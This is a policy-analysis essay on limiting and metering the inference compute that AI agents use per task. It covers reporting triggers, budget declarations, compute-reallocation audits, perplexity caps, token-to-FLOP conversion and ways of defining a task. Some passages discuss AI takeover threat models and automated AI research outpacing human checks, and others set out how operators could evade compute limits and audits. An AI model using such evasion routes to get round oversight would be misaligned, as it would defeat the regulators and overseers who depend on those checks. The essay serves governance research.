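Regulators could ask for reports of large runs instead of prohibiting them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests that cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft watch for inference that exceeds the model's training compute by some margin. The provider would report the use to a regulator unless the customer was trusted or already had permission. The regulator could then investigate what the customer was doing.

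A training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token, so a customer would have to use three times as many tokens as the model saw in training to trigger a report. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, so the trigger would be around 45 trillion, about 350 times the output of the Navier–Stokes run. A customer sending 10 million tokens a minute, the most Anthropic's fourth tier allows, would take more than eight years to reach the trigger.

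The trigger would also be higher for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text, although such models gain a lot from repeated attempts. A trigger at a thousandth of the training compute would work better. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would be 45 billion tokens, which would flag the Navier–Stokes run but not a billion-token software project.

Caputo acknowledges that the scheme would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone has to find out what the compute is for. The scheme might also fail if dangerous uses turn out to need no more compute than harmless ones. The evidence from hacking exercises makes this a serious concern, because some of the hardest exercises required 50 million tokens, which would be a modest amount for an ordinary software project.

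Caputo also discusses counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model towards the threshold that makes it a frontier model. With that rule, a small chatbot could become a frontier model just by being popular. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a different way to combine the two amounts, which they call imperfect:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here a and b are weights. The logarithms keep the training term from dominating the inference term, as it does in Aguirre's total. But a regulator would have to decide whether "inference compute" means the compute for one answer, one task or everything the model ever does. The score would be useful for limiting what an agent can do only if it counted the compute for one task.

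### Declaring a budget in advance

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, proposes three changes that the EU could add to its code of practice for general-purpose AI:

- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can choose for a single call.
- Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at several budgets, including the largest one available after release.
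- Providers would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

Under these proposals, regulators would learn what a model can do when customers run it with the most compute available to them, which regulators often don't learn under current rules. None of the proposals would cap that compute.

Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a hacking agent built on a model below the EU's training threshold. The model seems safe when tested alone with a standard budget. Once it can run code and search the web, it can look for weak points in a system, try attacks and look up newly published software flaws. The AI Security Institute's results with larger token budgets support this concern.

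The poster's real-world example is less convincing. DeepSeek's R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training, which is below the EU threshold. But both models reason at length before they answer, so efficient training may explain the match just as well as heavy inference.

The larger problem is that the declaration covers only a single call. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent may make hundreds of calls on one task, so an agent whose model has a declared maximum of 100,000 tokens could use tens of millions. Evaluators who tested the model up to that maximum would miss most of what the agent can do. GPT-6 Astra's costs on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a cap on each call could even be counterproductive. The reform would be much more useful if providers declared the largest budget for a whole task and evaluators tested up to that budget.

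Even an agentic task that made a thousand calls of a million tokens each would use only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading model. Caparelli Piochi's further claim that one agentic task can use far more compute than training the model is therefore wrong by a wide margin.

Caparelli Piochi acknowledges some limits to the proposal. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware with any compute budget, so its developer could only disclose what the model does at different budgets. Reasoning records help auditors only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

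### Requiring companies to serve more customers

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, makes a set of tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. One option would increase inference for outside customers by requiring leading AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving them. Another 25% would go to safety research, with the results and most of the code published. At most 5% would remain for making AI more capable. In an emergency, the government could raise the customers' share to 100%, which would stop companies from training new frontier models.

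This proposal addresses the danger that AI companies will use AI to automate their own research. Each model would help build a better one, and progress could become too fast for anyone to check whether the new systems are safe. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that an unrestrained race of this kind would carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control from people. A chip that is answering customers' questions isn't helping to build the next model. It also earns the company money, so slowing research this way costs less than leaving the chip idle.

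Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a more detailed proposal for the same organisation. Companies would log their workloads and publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In their example, a company raises the share of its compute serving customers from 19% to 51% and cuts the share going to research that makes AI more capable from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

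A company could try to disguise its own research as customer use, for example by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. Larsen and Dean would count customer use that later feeds into training as capabilities work. Neither rule would stop a customer from using the model for its own AI research.

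Supporters of a per-task limit are concerned about a different danger, that one person or agent could do serious harm with a very large amount of compute, such as attacking a computer network, whether the user works inside or outside the company. A minimum share for customers would not reduce this danger and could increase it, since companies would have more compute to sell and a legal reason to sell it. Larsen and Dean do allow compute for systems that watch for misuse, and the share for these systems rises from 4% to 11% in their example.

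A per-task limit might do little to restrict automated AI research. This research involves many experiments and coding jobs, most of which would presumably fit under a limit generous enough for ordinary software projects, and a company could run thousands of them at once. If automated research is the main danger, a limit on the company's total research compute addresses it much more directly.

A government could adopt both rules, since a company could spend 70% of its compute on customers while keeping each customer's task under a ceiling. The rules would conflict only if the ceiling reduced demand so much that the company couldn't find enough customers. It would then have to leave chips idle to meet its quota, which would make the slowdown more expensive.

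### Limiting perplexity

OpenAI has recently suggested a limit that does not measure compute at all. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, want AI companies to agree on successive limits to capability, with safeguards required before each step up. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is

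log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower values mean better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

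Perplexity would not reflect the compute used to run a model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the measure applies to the base model after pre-training. A model has the same perplexity whether one copy answers a question or 10,000 copies work on a problem for 88 hours. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges that written-out reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

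Companies under a limit on base-model perplexity could keep improving their systems through post-training and heavier inference. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would have a strong incentive to put more effort into running them.

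## Counting the compute an AI system uses

Proposals to limit inference compute measure it in different units. Aguirre's caps are in FLOP, while Larsen and Dean count chip-hours. Commercial providers set quotas in tokens and bill customers in dollars. They already count tokens closely enough to charge for them, but converting those tokens into FLOP is harder, and billing doesn't cover the compute a company uses itself.

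### Four possible units

| Unit | Who can observe it | What distorts it | Large and small models doing the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Provider and customer | Caching, hidden reasoning, different ways of splitting text | Ignores model size |
| FLOP | Provider, by calculation | Unknown model size, long texts | Counts more per token for the large model |
| Chip-hours | Whoever runs the chips | Idle time, type of chip, sharing between customers | Usually counts more for the large model, but not in proportion |
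| Money | Provider and customer | Discounts, profit margins, price changes | Depends on the price list |

The choice of unit can change which system appears to use more compute. If a model with 450 billion active parameters finishes a job in one million tokens and one with 10 billion needs ten million, the small model uses ten times the tokens but less than a quarter of the FLOP (2×10^17 against 9×10^17). FLOP is the better unit for a law because a token limit would push operators towards the largest model they could get, while a FLOP limit would leave more room for small models that make many attempts.

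An advantage of chip-hours is that an inspector can count chips. But a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so providers usually process many customers' requests on it together. To work out one customer's chip-hours, the provider needs a rule for dividing the shared time.

Money is the easiest unit to read, but it is less stable than other units because a provider can halve its price overnight without changing the computation.

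### From a request to a usage record

Suppose an agent built on one of Anthropic's models has just run a test and needs the model to decide what to do next. The scaffold sends the tool definitions, the standing instructions and the whole conversation so far, ending with the test result. Most of this text repeats the previous request, so if the provider still has the computation for that text cached, the model processes only the new part. It then reasons and writes its answer.

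According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, each response includes a usage record with separate counts for input read from the cache, input written to the cache, all other input, and output. Cached results last five minutes by default, and each use renews them at no extra charge. Customers can pay more to keep them for an hour.

Output tokens include reasoning tokens, even when the customer can't see them. In an example from an answer on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and replies in 300, and OpenAI bills about 3,300 output tokens. Counting only the visible text would miss about nine-tenths of them.

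Providers also define similar fields differently. Anthropic's field for input tokens excludes cached text, while OpenAI's includes it. If a request reads 100,000 tokens from the cache and adds 1,000 that the provider doesn't store, the figure would be 1,000 at Anthropic and 101,000 at OpenAI. In a record that a developer posted in *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, Google's service listed 15 input tokens and 18 output tokens, but a total of 175. The other 142 were presumably reasoning tokens, which had no field of their own. A regulator would need one set of definitions before it could add up counts from different providers.

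An agent makes many requests, and adding up their usage records can also introduce mistakes. When a Claude agent uses several tools in one step, it produces several messages with the same usage figures, and Anthropic tells developers to count them once. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the dollar totals in the company's agent software are estimates that the customer's computer calculates from a stored price list. For agents that Anthropic hosts, cache use appears in a record for the whole session, which is closer to what a per-task limit would need.

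OpenAI lets each organisation look up its token totals for a period and split them by API key, the credential a program uses to identify its account. Providers may delete the text of the requests sooner. Ansari's survey, which uses documentation from May 2026, found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that approved customers can have it keep no content. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. After that, an investigator might still have the token counts but could no longer see what the tokens were for.

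A token count can be badly wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. In July 2026, a user who runs chess games between language models reported a fault in the forum thread *Gpt-5.6* (Ben_B, 2026). In the worst case, the model reasoned for 21,064 tokens and replied with a four-character move, but the usage record listed 466,818 output tokens. The meter seemed to add the running total again after each block of about 512 reasoning tokens, so the error grew roughly with the square of the reasoning length. Ben_B calculated that OpenAI had charged about $320 for output that should have cost $36. A second user reproduced the fault, and OpenAI's staff passed the report to a specialist team. If a legal limit had relied on this meter, a fault of that size would have stopped customers when they had used only about a ninth of their allowance.

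### Converting one agent session into FLOP

A hypothetical session shows how far off the conversion can be. An agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and calls the model 200 times. In each call, the model writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and a tool returns another 500, so the text grows by 1,000 tokens. Each call reads the earlier text from the cache and adds the new text to it.

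Assume that the model has 100 billion active parameters, so it uses 2×10^11 FLOP per token, and that the prices are those of Claude Fable 5.2. (Anthropic hasn't published that model's size.)

| Entry in the usage record | Tokens | FLOP | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 21,691,000 | about 0 | $4.34 |
| Input written to the cache | 209,000 | 4.2×10^16 | $2.09 |
| Output, including reasoning | 100,000 | 2.0×10^16 | $4.00 |
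| Total | 22,000,000 | 6.2×10^16 | $10.43 |

Nearly 99% of the session's 22 million tokens are cached input. Multiplying all 22 million by 2×10^11 FLOP per token gives 4.4×10^18 FLOP, 71 times the correct figure. Counting only the output tokens gives 2×10^16 FLOP, about a third of the correct figure. A limit of 10 million tokens would stop this session after about 130 calls if cached input counted, but would allow a hundred such sessions if only output counted.

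A limit that counted cached input would also penalise long attempts. Because each call processes everything before it again, one session of 400 calls would use 84 million tokens, while two sessions of 200 calls would use 44 million in total. Context compaction would reduce the difference.

Ignoring the cache can also give the wrong count. If a slow test made the agent wait more than five minutes before its last call, the stored results would expire and the model would have to process 209,000 tokens of history again, raising the session's compute by two-thirds. The increase would be visible in the record because the reprocessed text would appear as input written to the cache. The count can also be too high, though by less. About half of the text written to the cache is the model's own earlier output, and if the provider can reuse results from when the model wrote it, the true figure is up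 to a third lower.

Not knowing the model's size is a larger problem for anyone outside the company. If the model could have anywhere from 30 billion to 450 billion active parameters, the same record could correspond to anywhere from 1.9×10^16 to 2.8×10^17 FLOP, a fifteenfold range.

The estimate also leaves out the work of looking back at earlier text. The cache doesn't remove this work, because the model still has to compare each new token with all the old ones. Take a simple design with 100 layers, in which each layer looks back using 10,000 numbers per token. For every earlier token, each of those numbers takes part in two multiplications and two additions, so the cost is

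4 × 100 × 10,000 = 4 million FLOP per earlier token

In this session, each token the model processes comes after about 106,000 others on average. Attention to those earlier tokens adds 4.2×10^11 FLOP per token, twice the basic compute for a token, and raises the session's total from 6.2×10^16 to 1.9×10^17 FLOP. If only one layer in ten attended to the whole text, the total would be about 7.5×10^16 FLOP, and the share of layers that do so varies a lot between designs.

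Prices are only a rough guide to how much compute a session uses. Anthropic charges five times as much per token on its small model, Haiku 5.5, once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which may reflect the extra compute needed to process earlier tokens. But its per-token price for Fable 5.2 is the same at any prompt length. It also charges $0.20 per million cached tokens on both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, although new input costs twice as much on Fable. With the smaller discount for cached input that Anthropic uses for most of its models, the Fable session would cost $23.44 instead of $10.43 for the same computation.

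Providers could remove most of the error by giving a regulator two confidential figures for each model, its number of active parameters and the compute it uses to attend to earlier tokens. The regulator could then use a fixed formula to convert ordinary usage records into compute estimates. A remaining error of 30%, or even a factor of two, would matter little for a ceiling meant to stop projects ten or a hundred times larger.

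The regulator would also need to know which model produced the tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on cryptographic proofs that let a provider commit to a model in advance and then prove that each response came from it. These proofs would stop a provider from reporting a large model's work at a small model's rate, but they wouldn't by themselves reveal responses that the provider never reported.

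### How ready the meters are

Ansari rates methods of governing inference as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. Token accounting and the separate counting of cached and reasoning tokens are both rated currently deployable, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all offer them to paying customers. Monitoring the energy used for inference is rated speculative.

"Currently deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that the figures would withstand dishonest reporting. Ansari finds that these methods are ready only if the provider cooperates. A usage record is the provider's own statement about its computers. Customers check it now because they lose money when it is too high, which is how the GPT-5.6 fault came to light. Under a legal limit, a customer close to the ceiling would have no reason to complain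 about a record that was too low. The provider might also benefit from the error, because it could sell more.

The rating for energy seems a little too low. Ansari notes that data centres have power meters and that chips report their own power use, but no provider in the survey shows the energy used for each request. Technology that exists and only needs integration should count as near-term under Ansari's definitions. Ansari expects the EU's energy-reporting rules could raise the rating to near-term within two years.

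Electrical measurements may be more useful for checking what a company declares. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a chip while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detector fitted only to the permitted patterns, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including deliberately disguised training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on an honest initial recording of the permitted work. It identifies the kind of work a chip is doing, so it could expose training that a company had declared as inference, but it doesn't measure the amount of inference.

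*Flop around and find out* estimates the FLOP in a training job from power draw, memory use and traffic between chips. The error is typically about 10%, and larger when the operator tries to mislead the estimator. Inference would probably be harder to estimate this way, since one chip may be serving many customers with texts of very different lengths. Outside signals like these are therefore better suited to checking a data centre's total than a single customer's share of it.

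### Counting a company's own use

OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem inside the company, so customer usage records would not have covered that work. Larsen and Dean propose logs and audits to check how companies divide their compute, and these could also cover such internal work.

Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in hours of chip time. Larsen and Dean sort the entries into four kinds of work: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company itself, and monitoring. The company's own inference includes its coding agents, its tests of models and the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. Each entry would name the user or account, the type of chip and the period. For inference, the company would also record the model, the number of tokens and the text itself, unless the user has a zero-retention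 agreement. The database would also link research jobs to the agents that started them.

Because chips differ in speed, the company then converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and adds them up. Larsen and Dean want the conversion rates published, presumably because a company could otherwise shrink its total by undervaluing its newest chips. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs helped make AI more capable. Classifying jobs this way is the hardest part of their scheme, and a per-task limit wouldn't require it.

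Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used, from the research that it says doesn't advance capabilities. This sample would usually include large projects. A project that used 10% of that research's compute would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once, but one that used 0.1% would have only a 3% chance.

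*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that an outside auditor has to establish both that the compute it can see is going where the company claims and that there is no other compute it can't see. A complete and accurate log of 90% of a company's chips would not show how the other 10% were used. The AI Futures Project has suggested giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee, along with interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers.

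MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a stricter method for cases where the two sides trust each other less. Devices on the network capture evidence of the work, and the system locks the records before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will choose. The inspectors then check a random sample on isolated machines, for instance by rerunning the computation. Checking a small sample keeps the cost down, and an operator who falsifies many records is still likely to be caught.

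Larsen and Dean consider basic logging too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even with those incentives. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail, so the 6% is best read as a target that nobody has yet tested at a real company.

With an error of 6%, a regulator could tell whether a company spends 20% or 40% of its compute on research, but the error would be far too large to spot one task. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s and the 6% referred to its total compute, the uncertain part would be 60,000 chips. At top speed, those chips could perform the 2.6×10^22 FLOP estimated for the Navier–Stokes output in about seven minutes. To enforce a per-task limit, a regulator would have to work from the individual log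 entries, which give the user, the model and the tokens for each job.

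## Deciding which compute belongs to one task

To enforce a per-task limit, someone has to decide which requests belong to the same task. A usage record shows which account used a model and how many tokens it used, but not what the work was for. If an account uses a billion tokens in a month, one person may have used them all to break into a network, or a thousand employees may have used a million each for their own jobs. Companies that build products on a model often send all their customers' requests through one account, so that account can hold thousands of unrelated tasks. An operator can also spread one task over several accounts.

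### Sessions, instructions, goals and outputs

A session, meaning one continuous run of an agent with its own history, is the easiest unit for a provider to observe. But an agent can end one session and continue the task in another. With a limit of 100 million tokens per session, it could do a billion-token job in ten sessions if each session left a summary for the next. Long runs that use context compaction already continue from summaries in much the same way.

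Restarting can make an agent lose its earlier reasoning, because commercial models often encrypt that reasoning and a new session can't read it. For this reason, the software in *SkillsVote* (2026), which sorts an agent's finished run into subtasks, resumes the original session instead of working from a transcript. Losing earlier reasoning greatly hurts performance on some tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 without it. A limit per session would therefore hinder some long tasks, but mainly by making agents lose information.

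A session can also include more than one task. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* that people at a computer switch between unrelated goals within a single session. Someone who keeps one chat open all day would use up a session limit on a dozen small errands.

A limit per instruction would count everything an agent does between one user message and the next. But "fix this bug" and "keep improving this product" are both single instructions, even though the second has no set endpoint. A user could also get a new compute allowance by typing "continue", and software can send that message as easily as a person can.

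A regulator cares most about the goal, but goals nest inside larger goals. OpenAI's agents proved intermediate results in order to prove a theorem about fluids. The theorem was meant to solve a Millennium problem, and solving that was presumably meant to show what a new model could do. The same work was thousands of small tasks at the lowest level and one enormous task at the highest. A law that defined a task by its goal would have to say which level counts. It would also depend on the user's honesty, since nobody else knows for certain what the goal is.

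That leaves the output, such as a proof, a program or a report. A regulator can at least identify it and ask how much compute went into it.

### Tracing the computation behind an output

Aguirre gives the most careful version of this idea in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. The "compute causal graph" of an output contains every digital computation for which a different result could have changed the output. Anyone calculating the total must assume that an earlier computation affected a later one if it physically could have, unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. They must also trace back any inputs that came from an AI model, stopping wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. The total compute in the graph is the "output compute".

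Aguirre's total includes training, but a per-task limit would count only the inference in the graph. Suppose one agent uses 40 million tokens to write a plan, another uses 60 million to write code that follows the plan, and another uses 5 million to turn the code into a finished program. The program's total is 105 million tokens, which exceeds a limit of 100 million. If a person substantially rewrites the plan before the coding starts, the first 40 million no longer count and the total falls to 65 million.

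Aguirre doesn't define "significant". If correcting a sentence is enough, users can reset the count whenever they like. If the change has to be a real intellectual contribution, someone has to judge each one. The cut-off suits Aguirre's main worry, AI that outpaces human control, because it gives people a reason to stay involved. It is much less suited to deliberate misuse, since the person making the changes may be the attacker.

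*Compute Thresholds*, a set of proposed rules that appeared on the Alignment Forum by July 2023, also measures the size of a compute graph, but for training runs. Inspectors would have to oversee any run in progress above a lower threshold, and the rules would forbid runs above a higher one by default. A developer who fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model would have to add up the compute for the original training run and both rounds of fine-tuning, plus the compute for any models that generated training data. The rules also weight each operation by its precision, from 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication to 1.33 for a 64-bit one.

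*Compute Thresholds* differs from Aguirre's graph mainly in where the tracing stops. It requires tracing back to before September 2021, whatever people have done to the data since. A developer can stop tracing sooner only if every input is random numbers or data that provably existed before that date. A date is much easier to check than the significance of an edit, and no edit can reset the count, but the total can only grow. A fixed date would work badly for tasks because each project that builds on AI-written text would inherit the compute behind that text, and a lot of what an agent reads online is now AI-written.

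### How the definitions handle hard cases

The table applies each definition to four invented cases and shows how many tokens would count towards a limit. One instruction starts the team of agents, another starts all 500 attempts, and work on the codebase gets one new instruction a day.

| Case | Session | Instruction | Goal | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 agents use 10 million tokens each: 60 million on a shared survey of the literature and 50 million on each of three problems | 10 million | 210 million | 110 or 210 million | 110 million per problem |
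| An agent spends 5 million tokens a day on a codebase for 200 days | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million or 1 billion | 1 billion |
| One user spends 90 million tokens on a report, and another spends 50 million building on it | 90 and 50 million | 90 and 50 million | 90 and 50 million, or 140 million | 140 million for the final result |
| 500 attempts use 2 million tokens each, and one is kept | 2 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 million or 1 billion |

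With a limit of 100 million tokens, the session rule would not stop any of these projects.

**A team working on several problems.** Under the causal graph, the shared survey counts in full toward each problem. The three totals add up to 330 million tokens although the team used only 210 million, so a provider couldn't check them by comparing their sum with its own records. Dividing the survey equally would make the sum match and lower each problem's total to 70 million, but a team could then lower every total by adding more problems to the list. Counting the survey in full makes more sense for a safety limit, because each solution drew on the whole survey.

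OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would be harder to divide up. Its agents exchanged millions of messages, so the graph for the final proof would include the earlier work on the Euler equations and any other group whose ideas reached the group that found the proof, including agents that were trying to prove the opposite. It might leave out groups whose messages led nowhere. People could dispute the exact total, but it would almost certainly be far above a billion tokens, and such disputes only matter for projects near the limit.

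Suppose an AI agent improves a codebase over months, and each version depends on the versions before it. If all of that work counts as one task, an agent using 5 million tokens a day passes a limit of 100 million on day 21, and after that even a one-line fix breaks the limit. Engineers could reset the count by rewriting parts of the code themselves. Reading and approving a change probably wouldn't be enough, because approval leaves the code as it was. A regulator could instead count only the last 20 working days, which would let this project continue indefinitely. But that would make the limit a rate limit, and an operator could get around it by spreading the work over more time.

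**Someone else can reuse a saved result.** Suppose the report lists the weak points of a widely used program, and the second user turns one of them into an exploit. The exploit took 140 million tokens in total, but the second user's provider sees only 50 million. The second user may not know how many tokens the report took. Aguirre's certified compute records would solve this if they always stayed with the text, but anyone can copy the text without them.

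Under full inheritance, a student who asked a chatbot to explain OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would also break the limit with one question, because billions of tokens went into the proof. Some exemption for published work therefore seems unavoidable. The European Commission (2025) exempts publicly accessible synthetic data from its count of training compute because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, go further and would exempt data that could be just as useful for training a different model. They would still count data that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

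A similar test for tasks would exempt compute spent writing a general software library and count compute spent planning an attack on one company's network. The list of weak points falls in between, since a defender could also use it to repair the program.

Aguirre's appendix contains an exception that matters when a person picks one of many attempts at a task. If a developer trains several models and discards many of them "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded models don't count towards the training or output compute of the one that remains. This is fairly reasonable for training, because the remaining model's capabilities came mostly from its own training run.

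The exception excludes nearly all the compute from the count when a task is attempted repeatedly. If a program picks the successful attempt from the 500 in the table, all 500 count, for a total of a billion tokens, because a different result in any of them could have changed the program's choice. If a person picks it, only that attempt counts and the official total is 2 million tokens, even though the compute used and the result are the same.

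The exception also contradicts the definition it is part of. If one of the rejected attempts had turned out better, the person would have chosen it instead, so its computation could have changed the output. Human judgement is a constraint when checking is slow, since reading 500 attempts at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. But an operator could have a program reject 495 of them and give a person the remaining five, and Aguirre doesn't explain how to count compute when a program and a person share the selection.

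The European Commission, by contrast, counts rejected training samples, because the selected ones would not exist without them. That is the better rule for tasks too. It still leaves a smaller gap, because the Commission excludes experiments that help only through what people learn from them. If someone reads 499 failed attempts and uses what they learned to write much better instructions for the last one, the failed attempts would not count. To close both gaps, a per-task limit would have to count every attempt at the same goal, which brings back the problem of deciding what the goal is.

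### Dividing work between accounts

An operator can split up a set of independent attempts without losing anything, because no attempt depends on another. The operator only has to collect the answers at the end.

Serial work is different because each step builds on the one before. A new account has to receive the state of the work, such as the code, the notes and a list of failed attempts, and its model has to read all of it again. This takes little compute, since a history of 200,000 tokens is 0.2% of a 100-million-token allowance. The bigger losses are the hidden reasoning, which can't be transferred, and any details the notes omit. The transfer also leaves a trace, because closely related text appears at the end of one account's work and the start of another's. A provider could look for such matches among its own customers, but not among a competitor's.

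Most teams of agents fall somewhere in between. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a scaffold in which a controlling agent saves intermediate results and chooses which of them each worker can see and build on. The scaffold records this as a graph, which the researchers can use to measure the compute used. An operator with such a scaffold could give a regulator something close to Aguirre's causal graph. But because the operator keeps the record, they could hide a large task by leaving parts of it out.

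The less agents need to communicate, the easier it is to divide their work across accounts without slowing it down. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run sent few messages for the amount they wrote, so even that project might have still worked if divided, as long as the messages got through. A per-account limit is therefore weakest against tasks repeated many times. It does more against long work that depends on a lot of shared context, which includes much legitimate software engineering.

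### What identity checks can show

Banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and regulators could ask the same of companies that sell compute. Erben and colleagues discuss such a scheme for large customers of cloud companies. A provider might record a customer's corporate structure, its ultimate owners and the stated purpose of the compute. President Biden's revoked order included a basic version, requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models.

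If a provider finds that ten accounts have the same owner, it can apply one limit to their combined use. That would block the simplest way of dividing a task, which is to split it across one's own accounts. But identity checks can't reveal whether ten different people are working together, and customers can misstate their purpose. Shared payment cards and internet connections are weaker evidence and can link unrelated people, such as those on the same university network.

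Even when a customer is honest, knowing which compute is theirs reveals little about how much each task uses. A software company with 5,000 engineers might use billions of tokens a day without any single project coming near the limit. Similarly, Erben and colleagues point out that a cloud company's records of a customer's total use give only an upper bound on the size of a training run.

A provider can still get a useful upper bound on a task's compute by adding up the usage of all the accounts that belong to one owner. If the total is less than 100 million tokens, none of that owner's tasks can have used more than 100 million without compute from outside those accounts. A provider could clear most ordinary customers this way without reading anything they wrote.

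### Reading content to find the purpose

For the customers that remain, the provider would have to look at the work itself. Software can already sort mixed activity into tasks quite well. Jiang and colleagues took 38 recordings of people doing computer work, cut them into pieces and shuffled the pieces of up to 15 recordings together. Their system then grouped the activities by task. It scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance level, and it miscounted the tasks by about 0.5 on average. Cutting each recording into four pieces instead of two lowered the score only from 0.980 to 0.968.

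This test was easy because nobody in the recordings was trying to hide anything, and because each recording showed one complete task, so the pieces often came from quite different kinds of work. The system also depends on recurring names, such as a project's title or website address, so it would be less reliable against someone who avoided using them.

It also needed access to almost everything on the screen, because a model examined the screen before and after each click or keystroke and transcribed the visible text. An AI provider doesn't have access to its customers' screens, but an agent's requests contain the files, emails and program results it is working with, which can reveal just as much. If a customer has an agreement that the provider keeps no content, the provider would have to sort requests into tasks as they came in or ban such agreements for heavy users.

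Aguirre hopes to avoid this kind of surveillance. Under the plan, regulators would receive measurements from the chips but have no direct access to data or models, though Aguirre still expects privacy objections. Chip measurements may be enough for a cap on FLOP/s. But regulators couldn't tell from them whether one output fed into another or whether a person made a significant change in between, and the causal graph depends on both.

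Caputo warns that abuses could multiply if a government can monitor in detail how people use a technology they may soon depend on. A provider could reduce the intrusion by reading only the work of customers whose total use exceeds the limit. But a task divided among ten unrelated people would go unnoticed, because each would stay below the limit. To find it, the provider would have to compare every customer's private work, including that of the vast majority who have never come near the limit.

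### Counting actions instead of compute

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, thinks these difficulties are a reason to measure something else. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, is concerned with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and gives four objections to regulating agents by inference compute:

- Researchers understand much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute. The relationship depends on the model, the method and the difficulty of the task.
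- Several people can run the same agent on the same task, perhaps without knowing about each other. The more of them there are, the likelier it is that one agent succeeds, or that one finds a dangerous shortcut.
- It isn't clear where one run ends. An agent may reuse a stored result without knowing that it came from an earlier run or how much compute that run took.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search. Later runs then use little compute but benefit from all the earlier work.

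The objection about scaling has weakened somewhat since 2025, because evaluators have measured capability curves for many models. A regulator can also set a limit from tests of the systems in use, without a general scaling law. The objections about separate users and stored results are as strong as before. Aguirre's graph answers the objection about learning, because it traces an agent's compute back through its training. A per-task limit that leaves out training compute would not answer that objection.

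Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow T. An agent that reaches the limit must stop, or consult a person and continue under careful supervision. The limit could count only actions that affect things outside the agent, such as calling other software or messaging people, and not internal reasoning. For several agents working together, Osogami would join their actions into a graph and limit its size in the same way.

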